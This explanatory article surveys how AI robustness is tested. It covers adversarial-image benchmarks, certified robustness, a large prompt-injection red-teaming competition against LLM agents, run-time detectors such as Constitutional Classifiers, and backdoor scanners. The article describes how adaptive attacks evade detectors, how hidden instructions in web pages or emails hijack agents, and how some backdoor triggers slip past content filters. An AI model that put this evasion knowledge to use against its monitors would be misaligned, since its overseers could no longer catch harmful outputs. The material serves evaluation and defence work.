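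Such a test usually measures robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Mądry and colleagues reported that their CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 46% against their strongest attacks and more than 64% against attackers who could not see inside the model. A report that gave only the higher figure would be accurate, but it would describe the model's resistance to a weaker attacker.

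### AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD has settings, such as the step size, and a poor choice makes a model look more robust than it is. Researchers testing their own defences have little incentive to keep adjusting these settings until the defence breaks. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers don't have to choose them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is black-box and doesn't use gradients.

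Croce and Hein found that some attacks fail badly on certain models, but at least one of the four always worked well. Different attacks also break different images. If one attack breaks images 1 to 4 in a set of ten and another breaks images 3 to 6, each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. Only four images survive both attacks, so the correct figure is 40%.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on this method, with more than 120 evaluated models. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 entries as of April 2026, for changes of up to 8/255. The last column gives the lowest score anyone has obtained with AutoAttack or another attack.

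| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Top entry, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Neural ODE defence | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

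An ordinary model classifies almost 95% of clean images correctly but none under attack, so accuracy on a normal test set doesn't measure robustness. The top entry, which was trained with 300 million synthetic images, drops by about 20 percentage points under attack. The attacks therefore succeed on about 21% of the images it would otherwise get right, using changes that most people wouldn't see.

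Models score lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, RobustBench lists the best known robust accuracy as 42.66%, for a model with 75.22% accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with ordinary ones and found that robust models are still substantially less accurate on clean images, especially on CIFAR-100, although the gap has narrowed over the years.

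### Defences that failed on re-examination

An attack can fail because no adversarial input exists within the limits or because the search was too weak to find one. Both give the same high score, so testing mistakes nearly always make the model look more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues noted that AutoAttack had lowered almost all of the originally published robustness figures it was checked against.

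The RobustBench leaderboard has several examples. MeanSparse would rank first on AutoAttack alone, but an attack adapted to its design lowered it to second place. The k-Winners-Take-All defence's score fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when testers ran some of the same attacks for longer, and according to RobustBench, an evaluation designed for that defence reduced a different model using it to 0.16%. Four other entries, two of them from papers at leading conferences, score between 0% and 1.35%, though all four were published as ways to make models robust.

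The Neural ODE defence shows how a standard test can overstate robustness. The defence adds a component to an existing model that had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. Under AutoAttack, the standard test, the new version scored 71.28%. When testers then tried adversarial inputs made for the original model, the score dropped to 64.20%. The added component had made the model slightly less robust, but it had also made AutoAttack less effective.

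Defences of this kind often disturb the gradient without removing the weakness. If a component adds randomness, or makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, PGD has no useful direction to follow and stops early. The adversarial inputs still exist, and an attacker who knows about the component can look for them another way. A test therefore has to include such an adaptive attacker. Tests of the input filters that many services run in front of a model need one too.

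A 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), recommends using adaptive attacks, trying several kinds of attack, and checking that each has converged, meaning that running it longer wouldn't help. AutoAttack automates the last two steps. It can't automate adaptive attacks, because a new defence can be tailored to beat a fixed set of attacks, perhaps unintentionally. RobustBench therefore invites outsiders to submit their own attacks, particularly for models where AutoAttack shows signs of overestimating robustness.

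### Proving robustness with random noise

The alternative to searching for failures is to prove that none exist within a given distance of an input. Randomised smoothing does this by having the system classify many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and return the most common answer. RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness because they usually just hinder gradient attacks, but it makes an exception for the method of Cohen and colleagues (2019) because it comes with provable guarantees.

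Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top answer. If an attacker moves the image by a distance *d*, the geometry of the bell curve limits how far that probability can fall. It must remain at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The top answer can't change as long as this is above one half, which gives the guaranteed radius

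$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.326 and *R* is about 1.16. An attacker cannot alter the system's answer for this image with a change shorter than *R*, whatever method they use.

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, which range from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.16 lets an attacker change any single colour value from 0 to 1, but not turn a black pixel white, because that changes three values and covers a distance of 1.73. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the whole image, the radius allows about 5 levels per value on a CIFAR-10 image and less than one level on a photograph with 150,528 values.

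The system has to estimate *p* by sampling. If 300 noisy copies all get the same answer, the 3/*n* rule for clean test results gives *p* ≥ 0.99 with 95% confidence. If 10,000 copies agree, the bound rises to about 0.9997 and the radius to about 1.72, so 33 times as much computing increases the radius by roughly half. Adding more noise also increases the radius, but the model makes more mistakes because the images are harder to recognise. The guarantee covers only the answer's stability, so a provably stable answer can still be wrong.

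### Proving robustness from the network's arithmetic

Formal verification works out what outputs a model could produce for every input in a region, without changing the model. The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers, but the resulting range can be wider than the true one. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network subtracts one copy of *x* from another. The true result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges gets −0.2 to 0.2, because it does not record that both copies came from the same input.

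If safety requires the result to stay below 0.15, this calculation is inconclusive. The verifier can then split the region in two. It gets a range of −0.1 to 0.1 for *x* between 0.4 and 0.5, and the same range for the other half, which proves that the result stays below 0.15. Leading tools track linear relationships as well as ranges, so they lose less information, but they still rely on splitting. The number of pieces can double with each round, so the tools run out of time on hard cases.

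An annual competition measures how far these tools have come. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Its results varied widely between sets of problems:

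| Problem set | Parameters | What may vary | Proved | Disproved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to every colour value | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Every colour value, by up to 1–15 levels | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Indoor robot camera | 0.5–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | A region around a sentence's meaning | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |

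The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as the smallest language model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments. Architecture matters too. The competition's image classifiers based on the transformer, the design behind today's chat models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers deliberately kept them to two or three layers, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly.

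The results are less encouraging for road signs, where no tool proved robustness for any of the 45 problems and the winning tool found adversarial inputs for 80% of them. The networks tested use simplified weights to save power, so a different kind of sign-recognition model might do better.

Proofs also give much lower robustness scores than attacks do. The best certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the competition's training benchmark was 35.49%, for a network with 57.19% ordinary accuracy. The 73.71% at the top of RobustBench comes from a different network, so the gap doesn't show that the higher figure is wrong. An attack test gives an upper limit on a model's true robustness, since a better attack might break more images, while a proof gives a lower limit.

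One RobustBench entry, trained to be easy to verify, has 32.24% provable accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But it classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly, so few buyers would want it.

### What the guarantees leave out

A guarantee covers only the region that the tester defined, which can be very small. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the robot-camera problems as allowing movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. A real robot moves much further than that between frames. A region that allows only faint changes also excludes a sticker on a stop sign, so a model can be certified for the whole region and still have a backdoor that a sticker triggers.

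These guarantees also apply to one input at a time. A certified accuracy of 35% describes the images in the test set, and a new photograph needs its own proof. Some properties can be proved for a controller's whole operating range, but that is practical mainly for small networks with few inputs.

The verifier may also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results for the tool that came fourth in the competition, 86 of them on the sentence classifiers. They recorded one for the winner, on a set of networks designed to catch faulty verifiers, and none for the runner-up, although its developers had written it in two months with an AI coding assistant. In the long term, the competition aims to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

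Rounding is a further problem because proofs usually treat a network's numbers as exact, while computers round them. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. The 2026 organisers set a single software version for checking such inputs, which makes the verdicts repeatable but doesn't establish which computer's result is correct. If a buyer's model runs on different chips from the tester's, the verdicts in a few borderline cases will probably change.

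Text raises a more basic difficulty because there is no agreed measure of a small change to a sentence. Adding "not" reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. The competition's sentence classifiers avoid this problem by converting each sentence into 30 numbers that represent its meaning. The verifier then checks the smallest box that contains the numbers for a set of rewordings. A rewording that is not in the set may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence.

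### Red-teaming language models and agents

For chat models and agents, testers therefore rely mainly on red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system break its rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes what was then the largest public red-teaming exercise. The security company Gray Swan AI hosted it from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes.

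The organisers set up 44 scenarios, such as a medical assistant with access to patient records, and ran them on 22 leading models. Each scenario had simulated tools, rules for the agent and a precise definition of a violation. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. An automated judge gave them immediate feedback, so they could adapt their attacks, which isn't possible with a fixed list of prompts. Experts from the UK and US government institutes ruled on appeals.

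Attackers made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model broke its rules in every type of scenario. The attackers succeeded much more often when they hid instructions in material the agent read, such as a web page or an email, than when they wrote to the agent directly.

| What the attacker wanted | Hidden in other material | Written to the agent directly | Both routes together |
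|---|---|---|---|
| An action the rules forbid | 36.8% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| A leak of confidential information | 29.8% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Content the rules forbid | 15.9% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Adoption of a forbidden goal | Not tested | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Any of these | 27.1% | 5.7% | 12.7% |

These percentages are shares of user sessions, and a session can contain several attempts. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%. The same competition therefore yields an attack success rate of 3.4%, 12.7% or 100%, depending on whether the unit is an attempt, a session or a type of violation. Developers publish their own red-teaming results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. To interpret any prompt-injection figure in a system card, a reader needs to know its unit, whether the attackers could adapt, and whether the developer's input filters were on.

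Comparisons between models need similar care. The organisers warn that joining late may have inflated the attack success rate for OpenAI's o3, presumably because the attackers had already practised for weeks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found only a limited link between a model's capability and its resistance. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently help much either.

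Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. Testers can therefore reuse a collection of strong attacks to screen a new model with little effort. The organisers kept 4,700 successful attacks for this purpose and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one query per type of violation, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the types, depending on the model. With ten queries per type, the success rate approached 100% for most models.

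The collection contains only attacks that had already worked, so these rates are higher than a newcomer would achieve. They also describe models from early 2025 and can't be applied to current ones. Reusing a collection can also understate a model's weakness, because a developer can train the model to refuse known attacks without making it any better at resisting new ones. The organisers keep the benchmark's leaderboard private partly for this reason. A reused collection is a good way to find a weak model quickly, but a model that passes still needs testing by people who are free to invent new attacks.

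### Why the number of attempts matters

The earlier calculation for 32 independent attempts works for any success rate *p* and any number of attempts *k*. The chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

At 1% per attempt, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 63%.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Nearly 100% |
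| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a model is made ten times as resistant, an attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is an obstacle for someone typing messages by hand, or for anyone whose account the provider closes after a few suspicious requests. It matters much less to an attacker who uses a program to attack a model on their own computer.

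Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. Suppose the average success rate is 1% because one task in ten has a 10% rate and the other nine have a rate of zero. After 100 attempts on every task, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the vulnerable tenth, so about 10% of tasks are broken, not the 63% the formula predicts. But an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts. Testers should therefore measure success directly after 1, 10 and 100 attempts instead of calculating the later figures from the first.

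The formula also shows how many attempts testers need to establish that the success rate is low. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who also makes *n* attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 10%, the testers must make about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker will, and all of them must fail. For an attacker who makes 100 attempts, that is roughly 2,800. This assumes that the attacker is no more skilled than the testers.

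## Can adversarial inputs and triggers be detected as they arrive?

A model that fails some attack tests may still be usable if a run-time detector catches the attacks during use. The detector is a separate system that checks the model's inputs and sometimes its answers. The best detectors make attacks on chat models take much more work. But researchers who design attacks to evade a particular detector have usually succeeded, and many published detection rates come from tests that didn't include such attacks.

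### What a detector can measure

Some detectors run statistical tests. The developer records what ordinary inputs look like, or what activity they produce inside the model, and the detector flags any input that falls too far outside that pattern. This method needs no examples of attacks, but it works only if attacks look unusual on the chosen measure. Other detectors are separate classifiers that developers train on harmless and malicious inputs.

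A consistency check alters the input or the model and tests whether the answer changes. A small disturbance to an adversarial input can often restore the correct answer, but triggers tend to hold the answer fixed even when the rest of the input changes a great deal. A check designed for one can therefore miss the other.

One detector for adversarial images runs the model *L* times, switching off a different random selection of neurons each time. If *F*ᵣ(*x*) is the list of confidences from one run, the detector calculates

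$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\right\|^2$$

If every run gives the same confidences, *U* is 0. If one of two runs gives "cat" a confidence of 1 and the other gives "dog" a confidence of 1, *U* is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The detector flags images with a high *U*.

A service can also monitor the sequence of queries from each account. A black-box attacker searching for an adversarial image typically sends many near-copies of the same picture, so the service can compare each request with recent ones. This doesn't catch an attacker who prepares the input on their own copy of the model, or one who already knows a backdoor's trigger and needs only one request.

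### Ten detectors re-tested

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one who knew how it worked but not its exact parameters, and one who knew everything about it. Six detectors did significantly worse than their designers believed, even against the unaware attacker. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

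One of the ten was a classifier trained to recognise adversarial images of handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of them when the attacker did not know about it. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average. On CIFAR-10 photographs, for which its designers had made no claims, it caught 70% of attacks but also wrongly flagged 40% of ordinary images.

The random-neuron detector did best. It caught 95% of CIFAR-10 images from an attacker unaware of it, and still caught 60% in the researchers' first adaptive attack. A better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but people still couldn't see them.

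Carlini and Wagner advise developers to report at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. Language-model defences have since proved just as vulnerable to adaptive attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that bypassed 12 recent defences, most with success rates above 90%. Developers had originally reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences.

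### What a detection claim implies

If a developer had claimed in 2021 that a CIFAR-10 classifier had 90% robust accuracy for changes of up to 4/255, the claim would have met with suspicion, because the best comparable figure was about 79%. If another developer claimed that, for 90% of CIFAR-10 images and changes of up to 8/255, a model with a detector either classifies the altered image correctly or rejects it, that would sound more believable, since rejecting an altered image seems easier than identifying what it shows.

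Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two claims are equivalent if computing time doesn't matter. Suppose the detector is robust for an image *x* up to distance *e*. It accepts *x* and labels it correctly, and for every altered image within *e* it either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Now take an altered image *x̂* within *e*/2 of *x*, and build a classifier as follows:

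1. Run the detector on *x̂*. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within *e*/2 of *x̂* for an image *x′* that the detector accepts, and return the label of *x′*.

The search always succeeds, because *x* itself is within range and the detector accepts it. The label is also correct, because *x′* can't be further than *e* from the original:

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{e}{2} + \frac{e}{2} = e$$

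A detector robust at distance *e* therefore yields a classifier robust at *e*/2. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Step 2 is far too slow to use with a real network, so the proof is a good way to check claims but not a practical defence.

Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best of the time. One detector's claimed robust accuracy was 75% at a distance of 2.9, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known result was 30%. Another detector had 5% ordinary errors, 20% false alarms and 19% missed attacks, which leaves at least 56% of images handled correctly. The best classifier at half the distance handled only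 10% correctly. The detector's designers had tested it with adaptive attacks, but the attacks were evidently weak.

None of this proves that the 12 claims were false. A detector might be a breakthrough, or unlimited computing power might make robust classification easier, although Tramèr knows of no way to use that power to do so. The robustness figures that come with proofs fit the theory well. A certified detector achieved 37% at 8/255, and a certified classifier achieved 39% at 4/255.

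A buyer can do the same check by halving the distance in a vendor's claim and comparing the claimed accuracy with the best result for classifiers at that halved distance. A claim of 90% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255 implies 90% without detection at 8/255, well above the top RobustBench result of 73.71%. The check needs a proper measure of distance, which the size of a sticker doesn't provide, so it can't settle claims about detecting stickers on road signs.

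### STRIP: looking for answers that won't change

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) detects a trigger by checking whether the model keeps giving the same answer when the image is altered. The main example is a model that reads handwritten digits but answers 7 whenever a small square appears in the corner. STRIP makes many copies of an incoming image and blends each with a different ordinary image. The model's answers varied when the researchers blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, but it answered 7 every time when the 8 had the square on it.

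STRIP turns this into a score using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If *y*ₙᵢ is the model's confidence that blended copy *n* belongs to class *i*, the score over *N* copies and *M* classes is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{ni}\log_2 y_{ni}$$

A copy adds 0 to the sum if the model is certain of its answer and 1 if the model is split evenly between two digits. A low average is suspicious. The formula measures how sure the model is about each copy but doesn't check whether the answers agree, so a clean image would also score low if the model confidently gave different answers for its copies.

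The owner sets the threshold using clean images alone, by choosing an acceptable false positive rate. STRIP needs the model's confidence in each possible answer but not its weights. Gao and colleagues tested it on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger:

| Images and trigger | False positive rate chosen | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, small square | 3% | 0.75% |
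| Digits, small square | 1% | 1.85% |
| Digits, heart shape | 1% | 0% |
| Digits, heart shape | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, two triggers | 0.5% | 0% |
| Road signs, one trigger | 0.5% | 0% |

These are strong results for small models and triggers that work on any image. On the road signs, ten blended copies were enough. The check added about 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 the model normally takes to answer, more than doubling the time per image.

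STRIP is much weaker when a trigger works only on certain kinds of image. Gao and colleagues trained a model whose trigger succeeded on 98.2% of images from seven chosen categories, but only 19.7% of images of ships and 12.4% of images of trucks. They concede that STRIP appears ineffective against such a backdoor unless the model's owner already has triggered examples to compare with, which is unlikely.

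For text, they suggest replacing random words instead of blending images. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends the procedure to other kinds of data, and *RAP* (2021) develops a check that needs less computation and uses one specially chosen word. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains that adding this word sharply lowers the model's confidence on clean texts but not on triggered ones. All these methods suit models that choose from a fixed list of labels. A chat model can word the same answer in many ways, so it is harder to measure whether the answer has changed.

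### ONION: removing words that don't belong

Many text triggers are odd words dropped into a normal sentence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, give the example "I really love cf this 3D movie", where "cf" is the trigger. ONION uses a second language model to calculate the sentence's perplexity, *p*₀, then deletes each word in turn and calculates it again. The suspicion score of word *i* is

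$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the perplexity without that word. A large positive score means that the sentence reads more naturally once the word has gone. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and gives the model what remains.

Across several attacks, models and datasets, ONION lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and cost about one point of accuracy on clean text. The average hides a large difference between kinds of trigger. These are the results for BERT, a language model that here classified film reviews as positive or negative:

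| Trigger | Attack success without ONION | With ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 40.3% |
| Common word | 93.3% | 38.6% |
| Whole sentence | 100% | 75.6% |

In a closer analysis of the rare-word attack, ONION removed the trigger from about three-quarters of the reviews. The attack succeeded 18% of the time when ONION removed the trigger and every time the trigger remained. About 44% of the words ONION deleted from these reviews were not triggers. The word "soccer" scored 86.90 in a clean review, and the trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in a different review, so no threshold could have removed the trigger and kept "soccer".

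Qi and colleagues acknowledge that ONION struggles with triggers that fit their context, such as a particular sentence structure or a choice between synonyms. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) showed in *MetaBackdoor* that a trigger can also be a property of the whole input, such as its length, so the text contains nothing for a content filter to find. The owner can still look for this kind of backdoor with a metamorphic test that varies a prompt's length but keeps its meaning constant. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* recommends investigating any product that behaves differently at 500 and 5,000 tokens.

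### Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

The best-documented detectors for chat models are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. The developers use a language model to generate examples from this list, then train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer for harmfulness as the chat model produces it, cutting it off if the score passes a threshold.

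These classifiers cover a narrow area, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In automated tests on jailbreaks held back from training, the model refused more than 95% of attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute.

Sharma and colleagues also had an earlier prototype red-teamed for more than 3,000 hours to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a domain. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, so the red-teaming result and the 0.38-point rise in refusals come from different systems. One apparent success was due to a deployment error that let through up to 128 more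 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Finding faults like this requires attacking the whole service.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successors. Further red-teaming had shown that the original pair could miss harmful answers that made sense only alongside the question, so the new classifiers read both together. To save computing, the developers added a lightweight first stage that passes suspicious exchanges to a better classifier and doesn't refuse anything itself. In the final version, this stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the chat model's internal activity.

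| System | Computing cost, relative to the last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The costs are shares of the earlier classifiers' cost, not of the cost of running the chat model.

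The final system clearly uses less computing, but it is less certain that it is more robust. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If attempts are independent, there would be a 12% chance of finding at most one even if robustness had not improved. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

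The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published in 2025, but their re-creation of the previous generation had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. All these figures come from Anthropic.

### False alarms at scale

A false positive rate that looks tiny in a paper can produce more false alarms than a large service can review. At 0.1%, a detector that screens ten million harmless requests a day raises 10,000 false alarms. If a person spent five minutes on each, reviewing one day's alarms would take about 830 hours, a full day's work for more than 100 people.

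Genuine attacks are easily lost among them. Suppose the same service also receives 100 attacks a day and the detector catches 95 of them:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8.7% |

The 1% rate that Carlini and Wagner suggest is useful for comparing detectors but would be unworkable for this service. Owners also have to measure the rate on their own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their first two systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, but the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's real traffic.

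A second classifier can review the requests that the probe flags, which are too many for any human team. In the final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to this second stage. Out of ten million requests, that would be 550,000, and the system would refuse about 5,000.

Counting alarms by account also helps. If the ten million requests come from 100,000 users who make 100 each, and false alarms occur at random at a rate of 0.1%, only about 15 of those users would set off three or more in a day, and a reviewer could check them all. In practice, false alarms cluster because a chemist keeps asking about chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did, so many of the accounts under review would probably belong to scientists.

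## How do backdoor scanners work, and how did they do in blind tests?

A backdoor scanner examines a model before anyone uses the trigger, whereas a run-time detector has to wait until someone does. Most scanners work by trigger inversion or weight analysis. The main evidence on both methods comes from the TrojAI programme, in which Reese and colleagues had research teams compete on models the teams had never seen. The best scanners often separated backdoored models from clean ones very well, but they were less dependable when the model or backdoor differed from those their developers had practised on.

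### Searching backwards for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the classic example of trigger inversion for image models. It relies on a trigger being a shortcut to the output the attacker wants. An attacker would have to repaint much of each picture to make a clean road-sign model read every sign as a speed limit, but would need only a small sticker if the model had a backdoor.

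The scanner takes each class in turn as a possible target *t* and searches for the smallest change that sends all its sample images to that class. A mask *m* sets how much of each pixel to replace, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and a pattern Δ supplies the new colours. An image *x* becomes

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

and the scanner adjusts *m* and Δ to minimise

$$\sum_{x} L(\theta, x', t) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

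The first term is low when the model labels the altered images as *t*. The second is the size of the mask, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. As in projected gradient descent, the search follows the model's gradient, so it needs white-box access. But a single change has to work on every sample image, so the scanner also needs a set of clean images.

The scanner then checks whether one class needs an abnormally small change. Suppose a model has ten classes, and the masks cover the equivalent of 95, 100, 102, 98, 105, 97, 101, 99, 103 and 20 pixels.

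1. The median size is 99.5.
2. The distances from the median are 4.5, 0.5, 2.5, 1.5, 5.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 79.5. Their own median is 2.5.
3. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.4826 gives about 3.7. This scaling makes the figure comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.
4. Dividing each distance by 3.7 gives the class's anomaly index. The last class has an index of about 21, far above the usual threshold of 2. No other class exceeds 1.5.

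The scanner reports a likely backdoor that targets the last class. The scanner uses medians because an outlier distorts the mean and standard deviation. For these ten sizes, the mean is 92 and the standard deviation is about 24, so the last class's size would be only three standard deviations below the mean.

The test fails if the backdoor doesn't make one mask much smaller than the rest. If an attacker planted a trigger for every class, all ten masks might cover about 20 pixels and none would stand out. A trigger can also change the whole picture. TrojAI's testers used colour filters, which they called "Instagram triggers", to challenge scanners that look for a compact patch.

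Some triggers work only on images from one class, such as a sticker that affects stop signs but no other sign. To find these triggers, a scanner has to search each pair of source and target classes, which takes 90 searches for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred. K-Arm, a later scanner, works on whichever class looks most promising at each moment, based on how small its trigger is and how fast the trigger is shrinking. In one TrojAI model, the true target's trigger remained larger than those of many other classes until the fifth round of the search. K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time than scanners that search every class in full, including Neural Cleanse.

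Models that locate objects in pictures are even harder to scan, because they label many boxes in each image. One TrojAI round allowed ten minutes per model, but Neural Cleanse and several similar tools took 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, which a TrojAI team designed for this task, focuses on the most likely classes and boxes and finishes in a few hundred seconds.

A search for a trigger in text can't move gradually from one word to another, so PICCOLO, another TrojAI scanner, represents the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those. It often can't recover the exact trigger, so it then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the likely words. It achieved a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 text models.

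Inversion can give an auditor a picture of the suspected trigger, whereas weight analysis gives only a score. The picture may be hard to recognise, so TrojAI's evaluators built a tool called FEUD that uses image generators to make recovered triggers clearer. They entered it in a 2024 competition in which 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. With FEUD's pictures, 92% recognised a clownfish patch and 82% a smiley, but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture, fewer than the 12.5% expected from guessing.

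### When the search finds noise instead

A small change that forces a model's answer may not be a backdoor trigger, because clean models are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues) reports that searches over all possible pixel values often end in adversarial noise, so a scanner may raise a false alarm on a clean model. If the attacker used adversarial training while planting the backdoor, the noise may fool clean models more than the backdoored one.

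Other false alarms come from natural weaknesses that behave like triggers. Ex-Ray, a TrojAI filter for these cases, checks whether the inverted trigger merely supplies features that already distinguish the two classes. The Ex-Ray paper reports that the filter improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

DISTIL, a scanner from 2025, narrows the search with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, DISTIL nudges the picture in the direction

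$$\nabla_x \log\frac{f(t \mid x)}{f(s \mid x)}$$

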